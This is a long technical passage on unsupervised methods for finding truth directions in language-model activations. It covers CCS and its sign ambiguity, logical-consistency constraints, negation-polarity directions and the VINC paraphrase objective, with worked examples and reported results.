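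The direction of the change varies between questions. When the "positive" text is true, it agrees with Alice for some reviews and disagrees with her for others. Linear ICA could use this variation to separate X and T, but it could not identify which of them is truth. If v and a are independent and balanced, the differences form four equally large clusters, one for each combination of v and a. There are three ways to divide four clusters into two pairs: by the right answer, by Alice's opinion, and by whether the two match. A linear probe can make all three divisions if the model represents all three features. After ICA rescales the directions to equal variance, the four clusters form a regular tetrahedron, in which the three divisions are geometrically identical.

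Something similar happens in real activations. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment where Alice avoids the topic "company", the plotted activations form four distinct clusters, which one can divide either by topic or by Alice's answer.

Theorems that identify causes "up to order" leave the order of the coordinates undetermined. This doesn't matter for disentanglement, where size can be the first coordinate or the second, but a truth probe has to determine which coordinate represents truth. If all the assumptions held, the result would be a list of candidate features like the one Burns hoped for, without any indication of which feature is truth or which of its sides means "true".

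Better pairs can shorten the list. Suppose the researcher controls the sentence that gives Alice's opinion:

| What changes between the two texts | Truth | Agreement with Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Only the appended answer | changes | changes |
| Only Alice's opinion | stays the same | changes |
| Both | changes | stays the same |

With the last kind of pair, Alice says "positive" in the text that ends in "positive" and "negative" in the text that ends in "negative". Agreement with her is then the same in both texts, so it cancels in the difference. In the simplified model, the difference is 2aT plus a constant, and normalisation removes the constant. The term avW also cancels, although cluster normalisation would leave it in place. This calculation ignores more complicated interactions inside the model, but it needs no right answers.

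It does need a distractor that somebody has identified and can edit. *I Predict Therefore I Am* notes that it is hard to write two texts that differ only in the intended respect, even for simple concepts. If the distractor is a belief that the prompt never mentions, such as what most economists think about the question, the prompt has no sentence to edit. To separate that belief from truth, a researcher would need pairs in which only one of them changes, and finding those pairs requires knowing where most economists are wrong.

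## Adding logical relations beyond negation

Logical relations can link different questions, which the CCS loss does not do. For example, a probe that accepts "Cats are mammals" and "Ice floats on water" but rejects the sentence joining them with "and" has made a mistake that we can detect without labels.

### Six statements, four worlds

Let A be "Cats are mammals" and B be "Paris is in Spain". Consider six statements: A, not A, B, not B, "A and B", and "A or B" (meaning that at least one of them is true). With a yes or no for each, there are 2⁶ = 64 labellings. Requiring only that a statement and its negation get opposite answers leaves 16, because A, B and the two compound statements can still each go either way. If "and" and "or" must also keep their usual meanings, the answers for A and B fix all the others, and four labellings are left:

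| World | A | Not A | B | Not B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Only A true | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Only B true | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Neither true | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The second row describes the actual world, but someone who believed any of the other three would not be contradicting himself. (The exact reverse of the second row is not in the table, so compound statements can also help to decide which side is "true".)

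If n facts don't constrain one another, they have 2ⁿ consistent labellings, one for each way the world could be. Ten such facts and the 45 conjunctions of two of them have 2⁵⁵ labellings, of which 1,024 are consistent. Adding the conjunctions rules out none of the 1,024 labellings of the ten facts themselves, because each extends to the conjunctions in exactly one consistent way. A probe that can output anything can therefore still give any set of answers to the questions about the ten facts at the lowest loss.

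Logical constraints rule out features whose answers to compound questions don't follow from their answers to the parts. For example, the feature "begins with a vowel" answers yes to "Are cats mammals?" and no to "Does ice float on water?". "Are cats mammals, and does ice float on water?" also begins with a vowel, so the feature answers yes where logic requires no. To stay consistent, a probe would need a feature that checks whether both parts begin with a vowel, which a model has even less reason to represent. A feature that tracks a random word added to each question would also fail, because it gives random answers to A, B and "A and B", and half of the eight possible combinations are inconsistent.

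### Probabilities instead of yes and no

Since a model may not represent a statement as definitely true or false, a probe might output probabilities. These are coherent if they come from a weighted mixture of possible worlds. Suppose the four rows have weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. A statement's probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, so A gets 0.7, B gets 0.2, "A and B" gets 0.1 and "A or B" gets 0.8.

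One can also check coherence without finding the weights. It is enough that logical truths get 1, contradictions get 0, and any two statements satisfy

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

Unlike negation consistency, this equation excludes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything, because 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5. It also fixes the scale of the probabilities. Negation consistency permits any distortion that treats p and 1 − p symmetrically, such as replacing p with p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 0.9 into 0.99 and 0.1 into 0.01. But if P(A) = 0.9 is made up of 0.6 and 0.3, the distorted parts are 0.69 and 0.16, which add up to 0.85 rather than 0.99. No such distortion satisfies the equation for every split.

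However, the equation doesn't determine which world is actual. All four labellings satisfy it, as does every mixture of them, including the one that gives each world a weight of ¼ and so represents no knowledge of which is actual. Adding a confidence term would exclude the mixtures but leave all four labellings. It would also push the probe towards a definite answer where the model has none.

### Searching for a concept by its shape

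*Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (Hänni et al., 2023) proposes building such requirements into the search. The method starts with a concept, such as truth, and a list of relations it should satisfy. Each relation applies to small groups of texts and becomes a loss term, which is zero when a feature's values on those texts fit the relation. The researcher takes a weighted sum of the terms and looks in the activations for the feature with the lowest total. CCS is the case where the groups are pairs. If another feature that is at least as natural for the model could also score well, the researcher adds a relation which that feature violates.

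For truth, they suggest using all the inference rules of a formal logic. A yes/no labelling is then consistent if it describes some possible world. Equivalently, each statement and its negation get opposite labels, every axiom is labelled "yes", and the conclusion of an inference rule is labelled "yes" whenever all its premises are. The second description is more useful for training because researchers can check it on a few texts at a time.

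In the version they work out, the only inference rule is modus ponens, which derives Q from P and "if P then Q". A suitable loss term is

min{p(P), p(if P then Q), 1 − p(Q)}²

The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a mistake that such a term would penalise. A question-answering model called Macaw answered "Yes" to whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but "No" to whether a sparrow has feet. If a probe gave these statements 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss would be min{0.9, 0.9, 0.8}² = 0.64. Raising the last output to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.01. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be extended to values between 0 and 1 in other ways, and that they know of no principled way to choose between them.

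A single rule of this kind excludes very little. Three statements can be labelled in eight ways, and the sparrow rule forbids only one of them (yes, yes, no). *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which tests language models on such relations, assigns an informativeness of 0.193 to transitivity and 1 to negation. These values match the number of bits each relation supplies, log₂(8/7) and log₂(4/2). Modus ponens needs axioms such as "if Q, then (if P then Q)" to exclude the other inconsistent labellings.

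Those axioms don't fit ordinary English well. In formal logic, "If Paris is in Spain, then cats are mammals" is true because Paris is not in Spain, but a model trained on ordinary text may not treat it as true. Hänni and colleagues also worry that a model may fail to distinguish clearly between "P and Q", "P implies Q" and "suppose P; then Q". They suggest restricting the search to carefully chosen sentences, such as combinations of statements about the height of a famous building.

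Another advantage of such statements is that they constrain one another. Suppose ten statements say that a building is taller than 100 metres, taller than 200 metres, and so on up to 1,000. There are 1,024 ways to label them true or false, but only 11 are consistent, because a building taller than 300 metres, for example, is also taller than 200. Each of the 11 corresponds to a possible height, so we can't determine from logic alone which is right.

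Hänni and colleagues hope, but don't prove, that their search will find truth because truth is the most natural feature with the required shape. They had not run any of the new experiments when they published the proposal. They knew that other features might also fit, because the same problem arises in another of their examples. To find a model's preferences, one could look for a feature that ranks gambles according to the axioms of rational choice. But ranking gambles by the average of any quantity satisfies those axioms, whether or not the model is trying to obtain that quantity. In a footnote, they compare their approach to the coherence theory of truth, on which statements are true because they fit together. They write that adding labelled examples such as "2 + 2 = 4" would be like adding constraints from the correspondence theory, on which statements are true because they match the facts.

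### Levinstein and Herrmann's counterexamples

According to Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, "coherence properties alone can't guarantee identification of truth". One of their examples is the property "true and commonly believed". Let C(x) mean that x is commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and C(x)) + Pr(not x, or not C(x)) = 1

because the second statement is the negation of the first. The same holds for any other property in place of C. They add that checking all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

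The equation is correct, but it doesn't quite describe CCS, which applies the same probe to x and to "not x". Suppose x is true but most people reject it. Then x is not commonly believed and "not x" is not true, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" outputs 0 on both texts, and the consistency term is 1. To reach zero loss, the probe would have to detect a different property in the negated text.

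Another example is "believed by most people". This passes the negation test if everyone has an opinion and there are no ties, but it can fail a similar test for "and". Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only one believes "A and B". Adding a constraint for "and" would therefore penalise a probe that tracks majority opinion on such statements.

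Their conclusion still holds after these corrections because we can repair the counterexamples. If we take the majority's answer to each simple question and work out the compound statements from those answers, we get one of the 2^n consistent labellings, although the majority might not accept all of it. Beliefs that are already complete and consistent don't need this repair, whether a person holds them or a model simulates that person.

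Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS on LLaMA 30b's activations for statements about science and companies, each paired with its negation. The probes reached losses between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The minimum is 50% because labels are used to choose which side counts as "true". Most of the probes had learned to detect whether a statement contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted each group's mean activation, but the reported figures came from small neural networks with a hidden layer, which can exploit other differences between the groups.

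Adding "and" and "or" might not exclude this solution. A probe that accepts every statement without a "not" accepts A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", and rejects the negations of A and B, which matches the first row of the table. Excluding this probe requires either compounds that contain a negation, such as "not A, or B", or a relation between the facts themselves. For example, Paris can't be in both Spain and Italy, but the probe accepts both "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is in Italy".

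Logical relations are also useful for checking probes trained with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on statements about other subjects and tested them on science, where they were 81% to 83% accurate. On negated science statements, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, well below chance. The probes had not learned truth, and comparing their outputs on statements and their negations could have shown this without labels.

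### Does a model represent many consistent worlds?

The best reply to Levinstein and Herrmann is that a model is unlikely to represent most of the 2^n worlds. To keep a low loss on thousands of compound statements, a feature must depend on a computation that evaluates "A and B" in the corresponding world. That computation is useful for the world the model treats as actual, and perhaps for the one that most people believe in, but it has little use for a world in which cats are mammals, Paris is in Spain and ice sinks. So few features may pass this test in practice. This is Burns's argument about truth-like features, with a stricter test for what counts as one.

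Compound statements might also reduce the number of solutions that reverse the answers on only some topics. If A is a claim about climate and B a claim about economics, a probe that reverses only the climate answers has to answer "A and B" as if the question were "not A, and B". It can do that only if the activations for "A and B" also carry the answer to "not A, and B" in a form the probe can use. Conjunctions across topics are therefore more promising than conjunctions within one topic, although this reasoning is untested.

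A more serious difficulty is that the model's own beliefs may be incomplete and inconsistent, as in Macaw's mistake about sparrows. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* finds that language models often fail on answer options joined by "and", "or" or "neither ... nor", even when they judge each part correctly. In its method, the model scores only the parts, and an optimisation program combines the scores according to the logical operators. This enforces consistency from outside the model, so it doesn't show that the model has consistent beliefs to find.

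*CCS on compound sentences* reports roughly 500 evaluations of CCS probes on Llama 2 70B, using conjunctions and disjunctions of answers from TruthfulQA. The results so far suggest that probes trained on simple sentences are unlikely to work as well on compound ones, or vice versa. If the model represents truth differently in simple and compound sentences, a loss that links them could penalise truth more than another feature that fits the logical relations better. Hänni and colleagues describe a trade-off in which using too few relations leaves too many solutions, but using too many may mean searching for something the model doesn't contain.

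### Training with more than negation

Researchers had trained models with logical constraints before CCS. As *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) used transitivity to generate extra training examples. For example, if a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering. They also penalised inconsistent answers during training. But they started from questions with known answers, so the labels determined which consistent set of answers was treated as true, and logic extended those labels to new questions.

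Among probes trained without labels, Bashkansky and colleagues (2023), in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to remove the remaining need for labels in CCS. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, went further and trained a probe with constraints linking several answers to the same question. Their method, LoVer, makes a language model write several solutions to each problem, ten in one of their checks, and appends either "This is a true answer." or "This is a false answer." to each. A small neural network reads the activations and learns from three requirements:

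- The two versions of a solution must get confident, opposite values, as in CCS.
- Solutions with the same final answer must get the same value.
- Exactly one of the final answers must be right.

Suppose the ten solutions contain four different final answers. The first requirement leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings, the second reduces them to 2⁴ = 16, and the third to 4. Together, the requirements rule out all but 1 in 256 labellings, but they don't determine which of the four answers is correct. They also don't connect one problem to another, so a hundred such problems would have 4¹⁰⁰ consistent labellings.

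Wang and colleagues used the trained probe to choose an answer in two ways. One adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer, and the other uses only the highest score for each answer. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for three small models from 2024:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 43.8% | 76.0% | 89.5% |
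| LoVer, summed scores | 53.1% | 80.0% | 91.4% |
| LoVer, highest score | 50.4% | 70.6% | 83.5% |
| Same network trained with labels | 61.2% | 83.2% | 92.1% |

Across the four main datasets and three models, LoVer with summed scores beat choosing the most common answer in eleven of twelve comparisons, with an average gain of 3.3 points over all twelve. However, an answer's summed score also rises the more often it appears, so part of this accuracy comes from voting. Choosing the answer with the highest single score depends less on the number of votes, and with that rule LoVer beat the most common answer in only four comparisons and lost in seven. The probe evidently adds information to the vote, but it is usually less accurate than the vote when used alone.

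The third requirement, which relates competing answers to each other, mattered most. Without it, the probe tended to give 1 to every text ending in "This is a true answer." and 0 to every text ending in "This is a false answer.", which satisfies the other two requirements perfectly. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring answer fell from 50.4% to 38.1%. Including the third requirement removed this degenerate solution without labels. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had found essentially the same solution.

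This requirement combines a rule of logic with the assumption that one of the model's sampled solutions is right. Wang and colleagues checked this assumption for a Qwen model on GSM8K and found that ten attempts included a right answer 91% of the time. On problems beyond a model's ability, all the attempts may be wrong, but the loss still rewards the probe for accepting one.

They also did not plant a distractor. Suppose each problem came with a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 42, and 42 was among the sampled answers. A probe that tracked the professor's answer would accept exactly one answer per problem and treat all solutions reaching it alike, so it would meet all three requirements however often the professor was wrong. A probe that accepted the model's most frequent answer would also meet them.

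## Which side is "true": the sign ambiguity and ways to resolve it

Even if extra constraints removed every alternative to truth, CCS could still return a truth probe with all its answers reversed. Replacing θ and b with −θ and −b turns every output p into 1 − p, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This is the flip from the second theorem applied to all the questions at once. A linear probe can always express this full flip, though it may be unable to express a flip of only some questions. The full flip leaves the symmetric loss unchanged.

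The bias of the original confidence term doesn't break the tie. A probe that outputs 1 on the true half of every pair and 0 on the false half has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the reverse. The bias doesn't break the tie when the loss is above zero either. If the two halves of a pair have scores of s and −s before the probe adds b, reversing θ while keeping b swaps the two outputs, which leaves the loss unchanged.

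### Choosing the sign with the test labels

Burns and colleagues score both a probe's answers on the test set and the reversed answers, then report the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call this step "truth-disambiguation". Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, state that the step is supervised and that they use it to keep the evaluation simple.

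The practice makes chance performance look better than 50%. Suppose someone answers n questions by tossing a coin. Her accuracy averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and a normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. Since an accuracy of 0.46 becomes 0.54, the average reported accuracy is about

0.5 + 0.8 × 1/(2√n) = 0.5 + 0.4/√n

If the sign is chosen to give the higher accuracy, a probe that guesses at random scores on average 54% on 100 questions and 52% on 400, the size of most of the test sets that Burns and colleagues used. This bias matters little for a probe that scores 80%, but a score of 54% on 100 questions is no evidence that the probe has found anything.

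A coin flip is also too weak a baseline, because even an untrained probe reads activations that contain information about the answers. Fry and colleagues found that probes with random weights averaged 63.9% accuracy over five datasets and three models (one model was read at two places), compared with 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for probes trained with labels. On GPT-Neo, the random probes did slightly better than CCS (56.0% vs. 55.1%).

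Random weights are equally likely to be θ or −θ, so without the choice of sign, random probes would average exactly 50% accuracy. Their entire advantage over chance comes from that choice. The same is true of CCS if its random start determines the sign. A direction that is right on 71% of questions would then score 71% in half the runs and 29% in the other half.

Burns and colleagues also choose the sign separately for each test set. Under that rule, a probe that carried over to a new dataset with all its answers reversed would count as a success. Anyone using the probe on unlabelled questions would need to know that the sign carries over too.

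### Conjunction and disjunction

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the sign without labels, which they don't use in their evaluations. Take a true statement A and a false statement B:

| | A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labelling | true | false | false | true |
| Every label reversed | false | true | true | false |

In the second row, "A and B" is true although A is false, and "A or B" is false although B is true. Reversing every label has made "and" behave like "or" and vice versa. Negation can't reveal the reversal, because "not" behaves the same in both rows.

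A pair of statements A and B reveals whether the labels are swapped only if one is true and the other false. If both are true, then A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" are all true, and swapping the labels makes all four "false", as they would be if A and B were both false. Burns and colleagues use two statements that the probe has put on different sides. The side containing their conjunction is "false", and the side containing their disjunction is "true". A statement and its negation always form such a pair, so "A and not A" should be on the false side whatever A is. But a model may recognise this kind of sentence by its form alone, without evaluating A.

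Burns and colleagues claim only that conjunctions can resolve the sign ambiguity in principle, provided that the model can evaluate them. The probe must also work on compound sentences, and early results on Llama 2 70B suggest that a probe trained on simple sentences often fails on them.

Normalisation creates another difficulty, which a small calculation shows. Suppose a true conjunction scores +1 along the probe's direction and a false one −1. If the researcher uses only mixed pairs, every conjunction scores −1, and subtracting the mean leaves 0 for all of them. The test has normalised away its own signal. Including all four combinations of truth values in equal numbers avoids this. A quarter of the conjunctions are then true, the mean is −0.5, and the normalised scores are:

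| Truth of the two parts | Score of "A and B" | Score if the probe is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| One true, one false | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both false | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A conjunction of a true statement and a false one scores the same as a conjunction of two false statements, whichever sign the probe has. The researcher can see which conjunctions join statements from the same side of the probe, so she can find the side whose conjunctions score the same as the mixed ones and label it "false".

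The test determines the sign of whatever consistent feature the probe has found. If the probe follows Alice's beliefs and Alice reasons correctly about "and", the test shows which statements she accepts, including the ones she is wrong about.

### Anchors from outside the logic

The base rate of true statements can help settle the sign. If a researcher knows that 80% of the statements in a dataset are true, the larger group should be the true one. This fails when the rate is close to 50%, as in the balanced datasets of Burns and colleagues, and it can also fail because of normalisation. Suppose truth contributes +2 to the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair when the answer is "Yes" and −2 when it is "No", and 80% of the answers are "Yes". Normalisation subtracts the mean difference of 1.2, which moves the two groups to +0.8 and −3.2. Without noise, the signs are still right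 and the split stays at 80 to 20. With normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 2, about a third of the "Yes" questions fall below zero, and the probe answers "Yes" to only 54% of all questions, which is too close to an even split to settle the sign in a small dataset.

The base rate also affects how far each group lies from zero, and the smaller group is now four times as far away as the larger one. A researcher could use this asymmetry instead of the counts, if nothing else skews the distribution. But for questions nobody can answer, the base rate is usually unknown too.

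**The model's own answers.** Another option is to choose the sign that agrees more often with what the model says. The model's answers don't need to be very good for this. Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers in front of the questions (for example, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon), which lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. If the two make independent errors, they agree on

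0.838 × 0.709 + 0.162 × 0.291 ≈ 64%

of questions, and agreement would almost certainly give the right sign on a test set of 400. With GPT-J, whose own answers were 56.0% accurate and whose CCS probes were 61.7% accurate, the expected agreement is only 51.4%. On 400 questions, the sign would then be wrong nearly three times in ten.

The prefix was also a mild test. Burns and colleagues found that correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, so the unusual text may simply have confused the model. Choosing the sign by agreement with the model's outputs fails more seriously when those outputs are worse than chance. When the prompt described Alice's dislike of capitalism, Mistral-7B's accuracy on texts about companies fell to 39%. A probe that was right on 90% of those texts would agree with the model on about 41% of them, so choosing the sign by agreement would reverse the probe's answers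 and make it right on only 10%. The method therefore fails in the kind of case for which people wanted a truth probe. Choosing the sign on easy questions, where the model has no incentive to answer falsely, would help if the same sign held on the hard ones.

The meanings of the label words might help resolve the sign, if truth points roughly from the "No" texts towards the "Yes" texts. CCS can't use this direction because normalisation removes it, but a researcher could save the means of the two groups of texts and compare their difference with θ afterwards. This assumes that saying "Yes" and being true point the same way inside the model, and the loss gives no reason to expect that. Some label words are clearly unsuitable. The direction from "negative" to "positive" in film reviews may represent pleasantness, and the labels "1" and "2" in the topic task mean nothing until the prompt assigns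 topics to them.

A researcher can collect answers from several models or people, rather than one model, and assume that most of them beat chance. Zhang and Martinez made the same kind of assumption about a single grader. If five sources are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. The answers alone can't show that the sources beat chance, because they would look the same if the labelling were reversed and each source were right 40% of the time. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary questions, but on common misconceptions most sources may fail to beat chance. Sources that have learned from the same text also won't err independently, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent ones would.

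A few labelled questions would replace any of these assumptions, as long as one sign applies to the whole dataset.

### When negated statements have the opposite sign

For methods that find the main direction among differences, the ambiguity appears to be a single bit, the sign of that direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives a short proof for pairs of true and false sentences. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations of pair i. The principal directions depend only on the sum of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ, and replacing dᵢ with −dᵢ leaves each product unchanged. Swapping which sentence counts as true in any subset of the pairs therefore gives the same axis, with only its overall sign undetermined. But choosing one sign is enough only if truth points the same way along that axis in every kind of text.

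Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied a case in which it doesn't, namely the failure on negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann had found in probes trained on affirmative ones. They explain it with two directions. In their model, the activation of a statement is approximately

μ + τ t_G + τ s t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

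A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two, so it learns something like t_G + t_P. In negated statements, truth lies along t_G − t_P, and the overlap between the two is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

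Bürger and colleagues used labeled activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B to fit both directions, then tested them on topics left out of the fitting. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. The AUROC for t_G was close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while for t_P it was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

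Their results also give the conjunction test some support. A direction learned from simple affirmative and negated statements separated true from false conjunctions and disjunctions better than one learned from affirmative statements alone. Adding compound statements to the training set brought little further improvement. But they caution that other kinds of statement may reveal more than two directions.

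Layer 12 turns out to be a special place to look. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes with labels at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10, these probes separated affirmative statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both. The overlap formula fits this pattern, since the relative strength of the two directions changes with depth:

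| Layer | Share of truth-related variance along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers | declining | larger than t_P |

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the transition may happen elsewhere, or look different, in larger ones. Vicidomini found a strong reversal about halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model. At the layer that worked best for affirmative statements, a direction fitted to them had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.954 on the negated facts. Good accuracy on affirmative statements is evidently not a reliable sign that a layer represents truth the same way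 in negated ones.

Whether an unsupervised method finds t_G or t_P depends on how the researcher forms the pairs. Vicidomini applied the principal-direction method to pairs of true and false sentences with the same polarity, mixing affirmative and negated pairs. The differences within these pairs lie along t_G + t_P or t_G − t_P, so the main direction is whichever of t_G and t_P is longer. The main direction matched t_P, with a cosine similarity of 0.959, against 0.157 for t_G. A probe along t_P gives confident, opposite values on every pair, so its CCS loss can be low. But it is right about affirmative statements and wrong about negated ones, or the reverse, so reversing all its answers doesn't correct it. The second theorem allows partial flips like this one, which the model represents strongly.

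Pairing each statement with its own negation avoids the problem, according to the formula of Bürger and colleagues. If the statement has truth value τ, its negation has −τ, so after normalisation the two activations are

τ t_G + τ t_P and −τ t_G + τ t_P

The two halves of each pair differ by 2τ t_G, because the t_P terms cancel. A probe along t_P would give both halves the same value, which the CCS loss penalises. Bürger and colleagues used such pairs for their CCS baseline, which averaged 84.8% accuracy on unseen topics, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. A probe trained with labels averaged 94.6%. The CCS result is still far from the systematic reversal that probes trained only on affirmative statements can show.

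Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, also has a truth direction with the same sign for affirmative and negated statements. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect a model's trust in them, found this direction using the method of Bürger and colleagues. It separated true from false perfectly within each polarity. The fit used labels for truth and polarity, so the result does not show that an unsupervised search would find the same direction.

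If the direction reverses between two groups of statements, there are four possible orientations instead of two, and an anchor has to settle the sign in each group. Using base rates requires knowing them for both groups, and using the model's own answers requires that they beat chance in both. A conjunction such as "Cats are mammals and Paris is not in Spain" could link the sign in one group to the sign in the other, if the probe works on such sentences.

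Researchers check negation because earlier probes failed on it, but other changes to the text can also move the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the directions learned from the two versions were almost perpendicular in some layers, and probes trained on the plain statements lost much of their accuracy in some layers. A sign chosen with one prompt may therefore be of little use with another.

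## Requiring agreement across paraphrases, personas and languages

A probe's answer to whether cats are mammals can change with the wording of the question, the speaker the prompt mentions, or the language, even though the correct answer stays the same. A researcher can therefore require a truth probe to be invariant under these changes, meaning that it gives the same answer every time. To apply this requirement, she has to know which texts mean the same thing, but not which are true.

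### What invariance does to the count

Suppose a dataset contains N questions, counting each wording separately, in groups of m equivalent wordings. Negation consistency alone allows 2^N labellings. If all the wordings in a group must get the same answer, there is one binary choice per group, which leaves 2^(N/m) labellings. For example, four questions in five wordings each have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 labellings, but only 16 give the same answer to every wording of a question.

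The four questions already had 16 labellings before anyone reworded them. Requiring agreement removes only the labellings that the extra texts added, as with conjunctions, so this is less progress than it seems.

Requiring agreement across paraphrases excludes features that depend on wording. "Begins with a vowel" is true of "Are cats mammals?" but not of "Do cats belong to the mammals?", so it fails. "Mentions an animal" is true of both, so it passes. So does every other feature of the content, such as the topic or what most economists think about the question.

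Paraphrases also make memorisation harder. A linear probe needs about two dimensions per question to guarantee that it can fit almost any labelling, so with five wordings of each question it needs about ten. But this assumes that the activations are in general position. Paraphrases probably have similar activations, so a probe that has memorised the answer to one wording may need few extra dimensions to fit the others.

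### Paraphrases and VINC

In spring 2023 a team at EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, worked on a successor to CCS, partly because its results varied so much between runs. They called their method VINC, for "variance, invariance, negative covariance". An extended version, VINC-S, adds supervision from labels.

VINC searches for a direction w of length 1 in activation space. Each question comes in k wordings, and each wording has a "Yes" text and a "No" text. Let c⁺ be the average activation of a question's k "Yes" texts and c⁻ the average for its "No" texts. The score of a direction has three parts:

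- **Spread between questions:** the variance of w · c⁺ plus the variance of w · c⁻. This plays the role of the confidence term in CCS.
- **Variation across paraphrases:** the variance among the k wordings of the same text, averaged over questions and added up for the two halves.
- **Negation:** the covariance between w · c⁺ and w · c⁻, which is negative when the two halves of a pair tend to lie on opposite sides.

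The objective rewards the first and penalises the other two:

score(w) = α × spread − β × variation − 2γ × covariance

The researcher sets the weights α, β and γ. With one wording per question and α = γ = 1, the score is the variance of the difference between the two halves, so VINC reduces to the PCA method that Burns and colleagues proposed alongside CCS.

Each part is a quadratic function of w, because the variance of some data along w equals wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the data. The whole score can therefore be written as wᵀAw, with

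A = α(C₊₊ + C₋₋) − β(W₊ + W₋) − γ(C₊₋ + C₋₊)

C₊₊ and C₋₋ are the covariance matrices of the averages c⁺ and c⁻, C₊₋ and C₋₊ are the covariances between them, and W₊ and W₋ are the average covariance matrices among the wordings of one text. To maximise wᵀAw while keeping wᵀw = 1, we introduce a multiplier λ and set the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero:

2Aw − 2λw = 0, so Aw = λw

So w must be an eigenvector of A, a vector that A only rescales. Its score is wᵀAw = λwᵀw = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Because A contains subtractions, some eigenvalues may be negative, and "largest" means most positive rather than furthest from zero.

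The solution involves no random start, so the same data always give the same direction, apart from its sign. Disagreement between runs therefore can't serve as a warning, but a small gap between the two largest eigenvalues can. Reversing w leaves the score unchanged, so EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose the sign.

An invented example with k = 4 and all three weights set to 1 shows which distractors the objective removes. Truth puts the two halves of a pair at +1 and −1, in either order, and each distractor moves them three times as far from zero.

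| Direction | Spread | Variation | −2 × covariance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Random word, drawn anew for each wording, combined with the answer | 4.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Alice's opinion, the same in every wording, combined with the answer | 18 | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Topic, the same in both halves | 18 | 0 | −18 | 0 |

With only one wording per question, the random word would score 36, well above truth. Averaging over four wordings lowers this to 9, which is still too high, and the penalty for variation then brings it below zero. Alice's opinion keeps its full score of 36 because rewording the question doesn't affect it.

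Paraphrases can also help a probe avoid the truth direction that reverses under negation. "Seven is odd" and "Seven is not even" have the same truth value τ but opposite polarity. In the model of Bürger and colleagues, their activations are τt_G + τt_P and τt_G − τt_P, plus a component common to both. The activations share the t_G term and differ only along t_P, the direction that gets negated statements backwards. A dataset with many such pairs would therefore penalise t_P, while paraphrases that keep the polarity fixed would not.

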